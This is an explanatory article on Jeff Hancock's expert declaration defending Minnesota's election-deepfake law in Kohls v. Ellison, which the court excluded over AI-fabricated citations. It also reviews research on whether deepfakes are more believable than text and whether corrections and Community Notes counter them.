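# Jeff Hancock's expert declaration on deepfakes in Kohls v. Ellison

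## What was Hancock asked to show, and why did it matter to the case?

*Kohls v. Ellison* is a federal lawsuit over a Minnesota law that makes it a crime to spread certain deepfakes before an election. A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with technology so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, and Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator, sued in September 2024, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, defended the law, and on 1 November 2024 his office filed a sworn expert declaration by Jeff Hancock, a professor of communication at Stanford University. Hancock wrote that deepfakes are more believable than text and that people have difficulty disbelieving them. The judge later refused to consider the declaration because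 it cited articles that do not exist, and she did not rule on whether Hancock's claims were true.

### The Minnesota statute

The legislature passed the law, section 609.771 of the Minnesota Statutes, almost unanimously in May 2023, in a bill that also dealt with pornographic deepfakes. Governor Tim Walz signed it on 26 May, according to *Kohls v. Ellison*, a summary by States United, which was Ellison's unpaid outside counsel on appeal.

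The Minnesota Legislature's *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election* sets two conditions for a recording or image to count as a "deep fake". It must be "so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it depicts speech or ..." that the person depicted never engaged in, and its production must have been "substantially dependent upon technical means" rather than on another person's ability to do an impression. The definition therefore covers a convincing computer clone of the governor's voice but not a comedian's impression of the governor, however good. It does not mention artificial intelligence, and it covers still photographs as well as video and sound.

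The law makes it a crime to disseminate a deepfake, or agree to disseminate one, without the consent of the person it depicts and with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election. Making a deepfake is not itself the offence. The law does not require an intent to deceive, so someone who shares a fake video to put voters off a candidate has the required intent even if they think everyone will recognise it as a joke. There is no express exception for parody. The law exempts broadcasters and cable systems when federal law obliges them to carry a candidate's own deepfake.

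In 2024 the Minnesota Legislature changed several parts of its law *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence an Election* (2023).

| Element | As passed in 2023 | As amended in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that the item is a deepfake | Knows or "reasonably should know" | Knows or acts with "reckless disregard" |
| Time window | Within 90 days before an election | Within 90 days before a party's nominating convention, or after absentee voting starts before a presidential nomination primary or a state or local primary or general election |
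| Penalty | Jail, a fine, or both | The same, plus loss of nomination or office and disqualification |
| Civil suits | Injunctions | Injunctions and other equitable relief |

The change in the knowledge requirement narrowed the law, since a person who was merely careless about whether a video was real no longer commits a crime, but the new penalties made it harsher. An ordinary violation carries up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine. The maximum rises to 364 days and $3,000 if the offender meant to cause violence or bodily harm, and to five years and $10,000 for a repeat offence within five years. Since 2024, a court must also declare that a convicted candidate for state or local office has forfeited the nomination or the office. Conviction also bars a person from being appointed to that office or to any other for which the legislature may set qualifications. The plaintiffs read this as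 a lifetime ban, which is a bigger threat to a sitting legislator than the fine.

Prosecutors can act against a deepfake. The person it depicts, and any candidate it injures or is likely to injure, can also sue to stop it from spreading.

### The plaintiffs and the Harris video

Kohls publishes under the name "Mr Reagan" and had about 370,000 YouTube subscribers when he sued. On 26 July 2024 he posted a video, just under two minutes long, in the style of a campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, then the presumptive Democratic candidate for president. It combined real footage of Harris with a computer-generated copy of her voice reading a script by Kohls. *Plaintiffs Christopher Kohls & Mary Franson's Verified Complaint* (2024), filed by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, one of the two legal organisations representing the pair, reproduces the script, in which the false Harris calls herself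 "the ultimate diversity hire" and says she learned from Joe Biden to "carefully hide your total incompetence".

Kohls labelled the video as parody on YouTube. Elon Musk, who owns X, then posted it there without that label, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Franson shared Musk's post on 27 July with her roughly 14,700 followers. Two days later she saw a post warning Minnesotans that sharing such material could be illegal in their state. She had voted for the 2023 law and against the 2024 amendments. She says she supported the 2023 law because of its provisions on pornography.

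Kohls and Franson contend that the law punishes political speech for its content, is vague, and isn't tailored to any particular harm. To challenge it before anyone had charged them, they had to show that it arguably covered the Harris video. This was awkward because it meant treating as possibly deceptive a video they also call an obvious joke. Their lawyers answered in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Opening Brief of Christopher Kohls and Mary Franson* (2025) that prominent officials had themselves called the video deceptive. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had said that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal.

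On 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the election, the plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would block enforcement of the law while the case went on. Ellison filed Hancock's declaration with his response, which was due on 1 November.

### Why the state needed evidence about counterspeech

Expert psychology may seem out of place in a dispute about constitutional law. The reason for it lies in strict scrutiny, the test that US courts apply to most laws restricting speech by its content. The government has to show that it is pursuing a compelling interest and that it has chosen the least restrictive means of doing so. Applied to a ban on election deepfakes, the argument runs as follows:

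1. The ban restricts political speech because of its content, so it must pass strict scrutiny.
2. Protecting elections from fraud may be a compelling interest, but the state must still use the least restrictive means of protecting them.
3. Counterspeech, which means answering false speech with more speech such as denials, fact-checks and labels added by users, silences nobody.
4. If counterspeech protects voters well enough, the ban is not the least restrictive means, and it fails.

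Nearly everything then depends on whether the condition in step 4 holds. Legal reasoning alone cannot settle that. It also takes evidence of what happens when people see a deepfake and then a denial.

The plaintiffs took the first step of their argument, and the rule about who must prove the last step, from *281 Care Committee v. Arneson*, a 2014 decision of the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind federal trial judges in Minnesota. In that case, groups that campaigned against school-funding measures challenged an older state law against false campaign material about ballot questions, which applied to people who knew the material was false or were reckless about it. The county attorneys defending the law argued for a less strict test, relying on *United States v. Alvarez*, a 2012 decision in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on lying about military medals without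 a majority agreeing on how strict the test should be. Judge Beam (2014), in *281 Care Committee, et al v. Ross Arneson, et al*, rejected the comparison because the medals law did not regulate political speech. The court applied strict scrutiny and ruled against the county attorneys. According to Justia's summary, *281 Care Committee, et al. v. Arneson, et al* (2014), they had not shown that the law was narrowly tailored, and it was not the least restrictive means of achieving any of its stated goals.

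The court put the burden of proof about counterspeech on the government, so the state loses the point if neither side offers evidence. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs' Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Exclude* (2024) quotes the requirement that defenders of such a law "dispel the generally accepted proposition that counterspeech may be a logical solution".

Ellison's lawyers turned to academic research because the legislative record gave them little to cite. In the complaint, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute recounts hearings in which the bill's House sponsor said he knew of no deepfake in a Minnesota election and called that part of the bill "prophylactic". As an example of the danger, he cited a fake video of Ukraine's president telling his troops to surrender. The Senate sponsor conceded that she had no concrete cases of harm to point to.

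The state needed a reason to treat deepfakes differently from the ordinary campaign lies in *281 Care Committee*, which voters were supposed to be able to sort out by hearing the other side. It had little need for an expert to say that deepfakes can be convincing, because the statute applies only to fakes that would fool a reasonable person. Hancock's claim that deepfakes are more believable than text would help show how they differ from ordinary lies. His claim that people struggle to disbelieve them comes closer to the legal question, because viewers could find a video very convincing at first and still stop believing it once the candidate denies it.

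The two sides disagreed about whether an expert could address the sufficiency of counterspeech. Ellison's lawyers called it a question of fact, while the plaintiffs called it the ultimate legal question, which is for a judge to answer. Judge Laura Provinzino sided with the state on this point, writing in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion to Exclude* that the effectiveness of counterspeech against deepfakes is "a fact relevant to the ultimate legal inquiry".

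### Hancock's assignment and the two declarations

Hancock was a natural choice of expert. He is the founding director of the Stanford Social Media Lab, and his university biography, quoted in Minnesota Reformer's *Misinformation expert cites non-existent sources in Minnesota deep fake case* (2024), describes him as "well-known for his research on how people use deception with technology". He gave a widely viewed TED talk on "The future of lying" in 2012. Minnesota Reformer's *Misinformation expert used AI to draft testimony containing misinformation about AI* (2024) reports that he published at least five papers on AI and communication after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, including "Working with AI to persuade", and that he had served as an expert in at least a dozen other court cases. The plaintiffs' lawyers initially accepted that he was well published in his field.

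The attorney general's office retained Hancock to give an opinion on how AI is influencing misinformation on social media and on "the psychological impact of deceptive deepfakes, particularly deepfakes shared on social media", as Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief* (2025) quotes the declaration. Neither subject is counterspeech as such. An expert could describe the psychological impact of deepfakes without comparing a ban with a denial, a fact-check or a label.

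The declaration ran to 12 pages with 15 citations, and Hancock charged $600 an hour, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert accused of using AI to fabricate court statement* (2024). He signed it under penalty of perjury. Provinzino described paragraphs 7 to 32 as background on AI, deepfakes and the dangers deepfakes pose to free speech and democracy. Opposing lawyers and commentators quoted paragraph 21, on why deepfakes are hard to disbelieve, and a sentence about text that seems to come from paragraph 19. The rest of the argument is available only in summaries. The law professor Eugene Volokh printed paragraph 21 in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Apparent AI Hallucinations in AI Misinformation Expert's Court Filing Supporting Anti-AI-Misinformation Law*. In that paragraph, Hancock said deepfakes are hard to disbelieve because the technology is so lifelike, and that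 social media make the problem worse because deepfakes can spread before anyone identifies and removes them.

Ellison's lawyers drew a stronger conclusion from this. In their brief against the injunction, they cited Hancock as evidence that "counterspeech is insufficient to combat the unique harms that deepfakes inflict", a line quoted in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs' Response Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Keith Ellison's Motion* (2024). According to the plaintiffs, Hancock had drawn the same conclusion himself. They said he described the characteristics of deepfakes, then asserted without support that counterspeech is "insufficient", a word he did not define.

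A second expert, Jevin West, supported the state. He is a professor at the University of Washington and directs its Center for an Informed Public, which studies misinformation. Paragraphs 7 to 23 of his declaration covered much of the same material as Hancock's. The last paragraph discussed the psychological effects of deepfakes and their effect on the marketplace of ideas, the theory that truth tends to win in open debate. Ellison's lawyers relied on West to argue that a reply to a deepfake is unlikely to reach everyone whose decisions the deepfake affects, and that it cannot help the people it doesn't reach.

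The plaintiffs' lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute answered, "This is true of all speech." No correction reaches everyone who heard the lie, so if incomplete reach were enough to justify a ban, the government could have won *Alvarez* and *281 Care Committee* too. The lawyers added that neither expert had considered whether measures milder than a criminal ban might work. Their objection about reach is a good one, and it means the state needs evidence that deepfakes still influence people who see the correction. Any such effect would be part of the psychological impact that Hancock was hired to describe.

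## Are deepfakes more persuasive than text, as he said?

In paragraph 19 of the declaration, Hancock wrote that people are more likely to believe deepfake videos than false text "because they engage multiple senses simultaneously, creating a stronger illusion of authenticity". The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute quoted this sentence when it opposed his attempt to amend the declaration.

Hancock gave a second reason in his explanatory declaration of 27 November, which Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations* reproduces in part. He tried to recall the bullet points from which GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, had drafted the paragraph. One was that fake videos of public figures would "exploit cognitive biases to believe video". The article cited in paragraph 19 does not exist. Hancock said he had meant to cite a 2021 editorial he wrote with Jeremy Bailenson, which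 he had already cited in paragraph 17.

### Belief, discernment and persuasion

The sentence in paragraph 19 is about credibility, or how far people believe that the event shown took place. It doesn't address discernment, which is how well people tell real recordings from fabricated ones, or persuasion, which is how far a message changes attitudes or votes. The Stanford Daily paraphrased Hancock as saying that deepfakes can "enhance the persuasiveness of misinformation", which is a bigger claim and needs different evidence. *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text* (Wittenberg, Berinsky and colleagues, 2020) makes nearly the same distinction between believing that an event occurred and changing one's attitudes because of it.

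A deepfake can deceive many viewers without changing many votes. Suppose 1,000 voters watch a fake video in which a candidate for governor calls farmers lazy, and 600 of them think it is real. Of those 600, 310 were already going to vote against her, and another 270 are annoyed but like her opponent even less. Only the remaining 20, or 2% of the audience, change their vote. A viewer who knows the video is fake may also come away liking the candidate less.

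### Why video might be easier to believe

Pieced together from paragraph 19, the bullet points and the editorial, the proposed mechanism runs like this:

1. A video reaches the viewer through sight and hearing together, much as a real event would. A written report supplies only words.
2. People rely heavily on what they see, often more than on their other senses.
3. When people decide what to trust, they use resemblance to the real world as a shortcut. Communication researchers call this the realism heuristic.
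4. The shortcut worked well while video was hard to fake, so people came to treat video as especially good evidence.
5. A deepfake supplies the sights and sounds without the event, and the shortcut leads the viewer to believe something false.

Most of the laboratory evidence that deepfakes are more persuasive than text concerns attention and memory, not belief. The editorial cites the Colavita effect to show that vision dominates. In the basic experiment, people are asked to make one response to a sound, another to an image, and both when the two arrive together. In that last case, they often fail to respond to the sound. But missing a sound doesn't mean believing something false. The effect also fits poorly with paragraph 19, where Hancock credited the combination of senses, because adding the image makes people less likely to respond to the sound. The editorial adds that people remember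 visual messages better than verbal ones, but people also remember film scenes they know are fictional.

That leaves the realism heuristic, which is directly about trust. It can fail when the video is fake, because a video gives the viewer more to be impressed by than a transcript does but also more to check, such as the mouth, the voice and the timing. Whether the extra information helps the forger or the viewer depends on how good the forgery is.

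### What the editorial supports

In *The Social Impact of Deepfakes* (2021), their introduction to a special issue of the journal *Cyberpsychology, Behavior, and Social Networking*, Hancock and Bailenson stressed that only a few studies had examined the social impact of deepfakes. They started with virtual reality studies in which people watched animated doubles of themselves. Some participants formed false memories of doing what the double did. Others exercised more or came to prefer a brand that the double used. The animations were fairly cartoonish, and watching yourself is very different from watching a politician.

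The editorial states outright that misleading visual information is more likely than misleading verbal content to create false perceptions. It attributes this to the realism heuristic, citing a 2008 book chapter on how technology affects credibility. It is more tentative about deepfakes, saying only that their impact "has the potential to be greater" than that of verbal deception. Hancock was similarly cautious in November 2024, when he summarised the editorial as saying that misleading audiovisual information "may be more likely to be trusted than verbal messages", but paragraph 19 of his declaration does not include the "may".

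Hancock and Bailenson cited mixed evidence on deepfakes themselves. Vaccari and Chadwick had found that a deepfake was unlikely to mislead people completely, though it left them less certain about media in general. Another team found that a deepfake of a political figure significantly worsened viewers' attitudes towards that politician, especially among groups it was likely to offend. That result concerns persuasion, but Hancock and Bailenson report no comparison with a text version. Their reference list also includes a 2005 paper, "Actually, a picture is worth less than 45 words", in which Garry and Wade reported that written narratives produced more false memories than photographs did.

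The editorial is a reasonable citation for the theory behind paragraph 19, but a poor one for the unqualified claim that people believe deepfakes more than text, because none of the research it describes compared a deepfake with a written version of the same lie.

### The plaintiffs' objection

The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that the editorial contradicts Hancock. They quoted its statement that "deception detection is approximately the same" in text, audio and video, and described its remark about greater potential impact as speculation. They did not quote the sentence that helps Hancock most, which is about the realism heuristic.

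The research behind the statement they quoted is about detecting lies. Participants read, hear or watch someone who is either lying or telling the truth, and guess which. The recordings are genuine. People do only slightly better than chance in any format, because no cue reliably gives liars away. Judging a deepfake instead means deciding whether the person ever said the words, and the clues include lips that don't match the sound or a voice that is slightly off. Someone who is bad at detecting lies could still notice these clues. Hancock and Bailenson drew this distinction, noting that nearly all the research on video had examined lies told in words.

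However, the plaintiffs' objection is stronger than the quotation they chose to support it. The next part of the editorial says that detection rates for deepfakes "are likely similar to other media". This is a guess, offered without data, but it is Hancock's own published guess about deepfakes and would have supported the objection better than the finding about liars.

Even if the guess were right, it wouldn't refute paragraph 19, because people can detect fakes equally well in both formats and still believe more of them in one. In another invented case, readers and viewers each judge 100 real and 100 fake items. Readers believe 50 of the real texts and 50 of the fake ones, so they are right half the time. Viewers believe 80 of the real videos and 80 of the fake ones, so they are right about 80 real videos and 20 fake ones, which is also half. Yet the fake videos fooled people 80 times and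 the fake texts 50 times. Only the objection's complaint about speculation stands, because Hancock supported a sworn statement of fact with a source that treats the greater impact of deepfakes as a possibility.

### Real and fabricated speeches in different formats

Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, tested 2,215 people on deepfakes directly. They ran five preregistered experiments, publishing their analysis plans beforehand. The experiments mainly used 32 short speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, half of them real and half fabricated. The researchers randomized whether a participant got each speech as a transcript, a sound recording, a silent video or a video with sound.

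| Format | Correct answers, fakes voiced by actors (501 people) | Correct answers, fakes with synthetic voices (1,006 people) | Fakes that drew suspicion when nobody had asked about authenticity (200 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% | 7% |
| Sound only | 81% | 65% | 13% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% | 32% |

Participants did little better than guessing when they had only the words. They did better with sound, and better still with sound and pictures. Accuracy followed the same order in an open online version of the test, which the team did not preregister. Its 41,313 visitors scored from 43% on transcripts to 83% on video with sound.

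These results mainly concern discernment, but they also bear on credibility. In the experiment with 1,006 people, participants judged fabricated speeches correctly about 27 percentage points more often from video with sound than from transcripts, and real speeches about 12 points more often. They therefore believed the fake speeches less often as videos than as text, the opposite of what Hancock wrote. They accepted the real speeches as genuine more often on video, which fits his theory.

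People who know they are taking a test may look for flaws they would miss on a phone. The last experiment partly addresses this problem. Groh and colleagues asked 200 people only what came to mind after each item, then counted the answers in which people suspected a fake. People still correctly suspected fakes most often in video, and they wrongly suspected real speeches only 5% to 9% of the time, depending on the format. But about two-thirds of the time, people who watched a deepfake video expressed no doubt about it.

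Another experiment, with 206 people, gives Hancock some support. The researchers took genuine footage of the two presidents and replaced the sound with an actor reading the same words. Participants recognised that the actor wasn't the president about 85% of the time when they only heard him, but about 75% of the time when they also saw the footage. The footage made the false voice more convincing, much as the realism heuristic predicts.

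These results come from an earlier generation of deepfakes. The newest fakes in the study used 2023 methods, which altered the mouth of a man who was facing the camera and already speaking. Video's advantage over transcripts was 29 points in the experiment with actors' voices and 16 in the one with synthetic voices. The experiments also differed in other ways (in the first, participants learned the right answer after each speech), so better voices may not explain the whole drop. But when the researchers compared the two kinds of voice in a single experiment, participants caught 83% of the videos with actors' voices and 72% of those with synthetic ones. If people were catching fakes by their flaws, better fakes should shrink video's advantage further and might reverse it.

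### Does the same lie work better as a video?

Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, come closest to testing paragraph 19 as Hancock wrote it. They made deepfakes with industry partners and a professional actor, then measured how many people believed an invented scandal presented in different formats. The data are from autumn 2020. The sample was 5,724 people and nationally representative, according to *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* (2024), a summary from Lucas's university, WashU. Participants scrolled through an imitation of a Facebook feed with real stories about the Democratic primary. Some feeds also carried a made-up scandal about Elizabeth Warren, a candidate in that primary, as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text story or a skit by an impersonator. Others had a conventional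 attack advertisement or no fake item.

The video deceived 42% of those who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%. Those rates are high enough to worry election officials, but the video was no more deceptive than the audio or text. This weakens the state's case, which depended on deepfakes being different from ordinary campaign lies.

The deepfake video made people's attitudes to Warren more negative. The effect was slightly larger than for audio or text, but the difference was not statistically significant. The video also did not worsen attitudes significantly more than the attack advertisement did.

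In a second task, the same people tried to pick out deepfakes among eight news videos, and their success depended heavily on a clip's content. Only 21% identified a fake in which Hillary Clinton makes an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% identified one in which Trump announces his resignation. The deepfakes people believed most readily were therefore the ones least likely to do serious damage. Partisanship also mattered, at least for genuine footage. When shown a leaked clip of Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with Russia's president, 50% of Republicans accepted it as real, compared with 20% of Democrats. If fakes work the same way, many people who believe a damaging one will already have opposed its target, like the 310 voters in the invented example.

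Other experiments have had mixed results. Groh and colleagues describe one, using three false news videos, in which people found the stories more credible on video than as text or read aloud. They also describe research in which deepfakes of politicians produced no more false memories than the same false news in writing, and in which a deepfake of a Dutch politician was no more persuasive than its text alone. Results from one or three videos are weak evidence for a general claim about a medium. The low and high scores in Barari's second task show how much results can depend on which clip the researchers choose.

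The clearest evidence in Hancock's favour comes from research that didn't use deepfakes. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) compared political messages presented as video with messages presented as text. Groh and colleagues report that people were more likely to believe an event had occurred when they saw it on video, but that video was hardly better than text at changing their views on the issue.

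Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber, in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate* (2025), call the evidence on persuasiveness scarce and say that political deepfakes may be no more persuasive or credible than false text. *Deepfaked online content is highly effective in manipulating people’s attitudes and intentions* (Hughes, Fried and colleagues, 2021) does not necessarily contradict this, because a deepfake can be highly effective without being more effective than a false article.

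### What better deepfakes might change

Two papers from 2026 offer more recent evidence, though neither compares a new deepfake with a written version of the same claim. In one, *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation*, 54 experts rated the threat from each format on a seven-point scale. Video deepfakes averaged 6.19, audio 5.91, images 5.74 and text 5.57. For politics alone, video averaged 6.31, but for health misinformation the experts rated text highest, at 5.80 against 5.13 for video. The overall ranking agrees with Hancock's, but it reflects opinions, and experts may worry about video for reasons besides believability, such as how it spreads.

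*Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) reports three studies of how flaws in a video affect its credibility. Visual flaws had a small effect and audio flaws had no significant effect. In the third study, which used realistic deepfake artefacts, only a combination of deepfake visuals and deepfake narration made a video significantly less credible than the untouched version. This gives Hancock some support, since a fake may not have to be perfect to get most of the trust people give real footage.

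Together with the Wittenberg results, this suggests that people would believe a flawless deepfake more readily than text, as they do genuine video, because it would look and sound the same. Paragraph 19 may therefore describe the deepfakes of 2026 better than it described those that researchers had tested when Hancock signed the declaration. This is an inference from real footage, and it assumes that people have not become warier of video since then.

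The same reasoning gives less support to the idea that deepfakes are more persuasive. If genuine political video is hardly more persuasive than text, a perfect imitation of it shouldn't be much more persuasive either. A fabricated scandal could be an exception, because a bribe or a racist remark does damage only if voters think it happened, whereas an ordinary political message can persuade people who never wonder whether the events in it took place. If voters would believe a video of the scandal but not a written story about it, the video could change more votes. In the Warren experiment, however, participants were no more likely to believe the video than the text.

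## Are deepfakes as hard to disbelieve and correct as he said?

A deepfake that fools no more people than a written lie could still do more harm if the false belief is harder to correct. In paragraph 21 of the declaration, Hancock blamed this difficulty on lifelike technology and rapid spread on social media. He also cited a study in which people "informed about the existence of deepfakes" could still struggle to tell real from manipulated content.

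The study does not exist. The reference, which The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted, credits it to Hwang, Zhang and Wang and gives page numbers in a real journal, but those pages contain unrelated articles. On 27 November Hancock said he had meant to cite a real article, by someone else, that he knew well. He stood "firmly behind each of the claims" in the original declaration, according to an extract in HLLI's *Acknowledgment of AI Hallucinations in AI Misinformation Expert's Declaration* (2024), a post by the plaintiffs' lawyers. Those lawyers accepted that he "could have cited a real study similar to the proposition in paragraph 21", according to WFIN's *Stanford prof accused of using AI to fake testimony in Minnesota case*. The fake reference is a good reason to distrust the drafting, but it doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

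### Two kinds of warning

Hancock's notes for the paragraph made a different claim from the one he signed. According to his recollection, which Techdirt reproduces, he asked GPT-4o to write that people have trouble telling real from fake "even after deepfake is revealed". The signed version says they have this trouble when they know only that deepfakes exist.

A voter who has heard of deepfakes still has to work out whether a particular video of the governor is one. If someone adds a note under the video that the governor never spoke those words, with a link to the full recording, the voter only has to accept the correction. Most counterspeech is specific in this way, so the sentence in the signed declaration has little bearing on whether denials and fact-checks work. The version in Hancock's notes would have helped the state much more, but it needs evidence that people reject specific corrections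 or are still influenced by the video after accepting one. Hancock was reconstructing his notes from memory, so we can't safely conclude that GPT-4o weakened his claim.

### Spotting a fake without help

The sentence Hancock signed is easy to support. In *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, Josephs, Fosco and Oliva asked just over 900 people to sort short videos of faces into real and fake. The participants knew that some were deepfakes, saw five examples before they started, and learned after every answer whether they had been right. Even in the easiest version of the task, they missed 27% of the fakes and called 28% of the real videos fake. The researchers also cite earlier work in which neither lessons about the harms of deepfakes nor cash rewards improved detection.

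Their main interest was in what happens when viewing conditions get closer to those of ordinary browsing. They changed one condition at a time:

| Condition | What changed | Fakes that people caught | Videos that the majority judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Half the videos were fake, with no time limit | 73.3% | 84% |
| Rare fakes | Only 20% of the videos were fake | 54.8% | 82% |
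| Brief viewing | Each video lasted two seconds | 65.3% | 82% |
| Poor picture | Heavy compression blurred the video | 65.5% | 72% |
| Divided attention | Viewers also had to count odd digits | 67.4% | 80% |

Every change made people miss more fakes, but for different reasons. Blurring and distraction made the flaws harder to see. When fakes were rare, people could tell real and fake videos apart about as well as before, but they became more reluctant to call anything fake. Brief viewing had both effects. A reminder to be suspicious might overcome the reluctance, though people would also call more genuine videos fake, and it can't restore detail lost to blurring.

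On a real social media feed, deepfakes are probably much rarer than one video in five, several of these conditions occur together, and nobody has asked the viewer to look for fakes. These differences suggest that people would catch fewer than in the experiment. The videos were also silent clips from a 2019 collection, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to the fakes of 2026. The silence made the task harder by removing the voice as a clue. The researchers had also discarded the crudest fakes, along with those they could not distinguish from the originals.

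Hancock was therefore right that informed people struggle, and he may even have understated how much. But counterspeech exists because people can't check everything themselves. It depends on somebody noticing the fake and others listening. The last column of the table is fairly encouraging about whether somebody will notice. The majority verdict on each video barely changed when fakes were rare, viewing was brief or attention was divided, though it was less accurate when the picture was poor. A group can often identify a fake that many of its members miss, which is what a system of user-written notes needs.

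### Believing the correction

A viewer who sees a correction may not accept it. In a second experiment, Josephs and colleagues had 298 people rate how sure they were that a video was fake, then showed them a verdict that was always right. Some people read the verdict as text, while others saw a version of the video in which software had exaggerated the flaws in any fake face, making it ripple and warp. Both kinds of verdict moved people towards the right answer. With the harder fakes, the warped faces worked better than text because people acted on them more often.

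Earlier research that the team cites was less promising. In one experiment, people who could see a detection program's result adjusted only 24% of their answers and reversed 12%. In another, people using a program that was right 90% of the time were right only 63% of the time. But software that gives no reasons is a weak form of counterspeech. A denial from the candidate or a link to the original footage may be more convincing.

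People can also accept a correction and still be affected by what they saw, which psychologists call continued influence. Someone might agree that a video of a candidate taking a bribe is fake and still feel that she is a bit crooked. Detection tests cannot measure this, because the person correctly says the video is fake, so researchers also have to measure attitudes after the correction.

This possibility became a central dispute in California, where Kohls was also challenging two deepfake laws. AB 2839 banned knowingly and maliciously distributing certain deceptive election content, and AB 2655 dealt with its removal and labelling on platforms. *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (Bonta, Binsacca and Liska, 2025) cited California's expert, Caltech professor R. Michael Alvarez, to argue that deepfakes can leave viewers unable to tell real events from fake ones. It added that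 deepfakes can affect voters' behaviour, including whether they vote at all, partly by spreading confusion and distrust.

Alvarez also described deepfakes as "sticky", meaning that they keep affecting viewers who know they are fake. Ayers disputed this in *Declaration of John W. Ayers* in June 2025. He was a health-informatics researcher at the University of California San Diego working for the plaintiffs, who by then included X Corp. He based much of his argument on two of X's own products, the AI assistant Grok and Community Notes, which lets users attach a note to a post once enough contributors with different viewpoints rate the note helpful.

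Ayers counted only three studies of deepfakes' effects among Alvarez's sources, and none of them can settle whether the effects last:

- Dobber and colleagues showed observant Christians in the Netherlands a fake video in which a politician from a Christian party joked about the crucifixion. On a seven-point scale, viewers rated him 4.31, against 4.62 among people who had not seen it. Their view of his party did not change.
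- Vaccari and Chadwick showed British participants a fake video of Barack Obama insulting Donald Trump. One group saw a full version that ended by revealing the trick, and two groups saw shorter clips without the reveal.
- Barari and colleagues, whose experiment compared a fake scandal in different formats, did not test whether a correction would undo the damage.

Ayers was too quick to dismiss the Dutch result on the grounds that viewers still leaned slightly towards the politician. Losing some goodwill among natural supporters could matter in a close race. But viewers answered the questions immediately after the video, so the experiment cannot show that the damage lasted.

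Vaccari and Chadwick's experiment is more useful because one group saw a correction. People who weren't shown the correction were not significantly more likely to say that Obama had really insulted Trump, but they were more likely to answer "I don't know". Ayers argued that this is the correct answer, since nobody can know everything Obama has said in private. People who saw the correction couldn't know that either, yet they gave the answer less often. The correction probably removed some of the doubt that the fake had created. This supports counterspeech, although the correction had the advantage of being in the same video, straight after the lie.

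For the rest, Alvarez drew on research into misinformation in general, which is reasonable when direct evidence is scarce. Ayers searched for studies comparing how long the effects of political deepfakes and other misinformation last, and as of June 2025 he had found none. But if deepfakes have lasting effects only because all misinformation does, this does not set them apart from ordinary campaign lies.

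Ayers also accused Alvarez of contradicting himself, because Alvarez had written that labelling misinformation is "generally effective at limiting its credibility and spread". The two positions are compatible, because a label can persuade people that an event never happened without repairing their opinion of the person in the video. Ayers's own argument has a similar problem. To show that deepfakes do little harm, he cited a long research tradition and concluded that "the effect of any communication is minimal", yet he called corrections, which are also communication, highly effective.

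### Reaching the people who saw the fake

Ellison's lawyers started from the point that some viewers will miss a reply. In a passage that the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute quotes, they then reasoned that "if counterspeech cannot reach viewers", it cannot combat the deepfake adequately. That goes too far, because a reply that misses some viewers may still reach most of them.

Even a very persuasive correction does little good if few of the people who were deceived see it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 400,000 people believe a fake video of a candidate. A correction reaches 30% of them, or 120,000 people, and changes half of those minds. That leaves 340,000 people who still believe the video, so the correction has undone only 15% of the deception. If it reached 60% instead, 280,000 would still believe the video, the same number as if it reached 30% and convinced them all.

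Corrections to a false newspaper story also miss some of the people it deceived, which is why the plaintiffs said that this problem is not unique to deepfakes. To answer them, the state would need to show that corrections reach a smaller share of the people deceived by deepfakes than by other falsehoods, or convince a smaller share of those they reach. In paragraph 21, Hancock wrote that deepfakes "can spread rapidly", but he did not compare their speed with that of other false posts.

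Corrections can also limit how many people see the lie. Ayers cited a study by Renault and colleagues of about 285,000 Community Notes, in which adding a note cut reposts by 49% and made authors 80% more likely to delete the post. Suppose the note in the invented example appears after 200,000 people have believed the video, and halves the number who would have believed it later. The total falls from 400,000 to 300,000, even if nobody changes their mind. But Hancock's point about speed is strong here, because a note can't undo sharing that happened before it appeared, and it appears only after contributors agree.

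The other studies of notes that Ayers cited are less relevant because they don't show how many people stopped believing a deepfake. He and his colleagues had found that 97% of a set of notes on Covid-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. In a survey experiment with 1,810 Americans, Drolsbach and colleagues found that people trusted notes with explanations about 4.8 percentage points more than warning flags without them. Even if a note is accurate and trusted, it can still arrive too late.

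Ayers tried to measure counterspeech against deepfakes using the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, which Alvarez had cited as evidence of the problem. After removing duplicates and broken links, he had 656 posts. He found some form of counterspeech on 406 of them, or 62%. Of the other 250, he judged that California's laws did not cover 211, for instance because no reasonable person would think the picture was real. Combining the two groups, he reported that 94.1% of the posts either had counterspeech or fell outside the laws.

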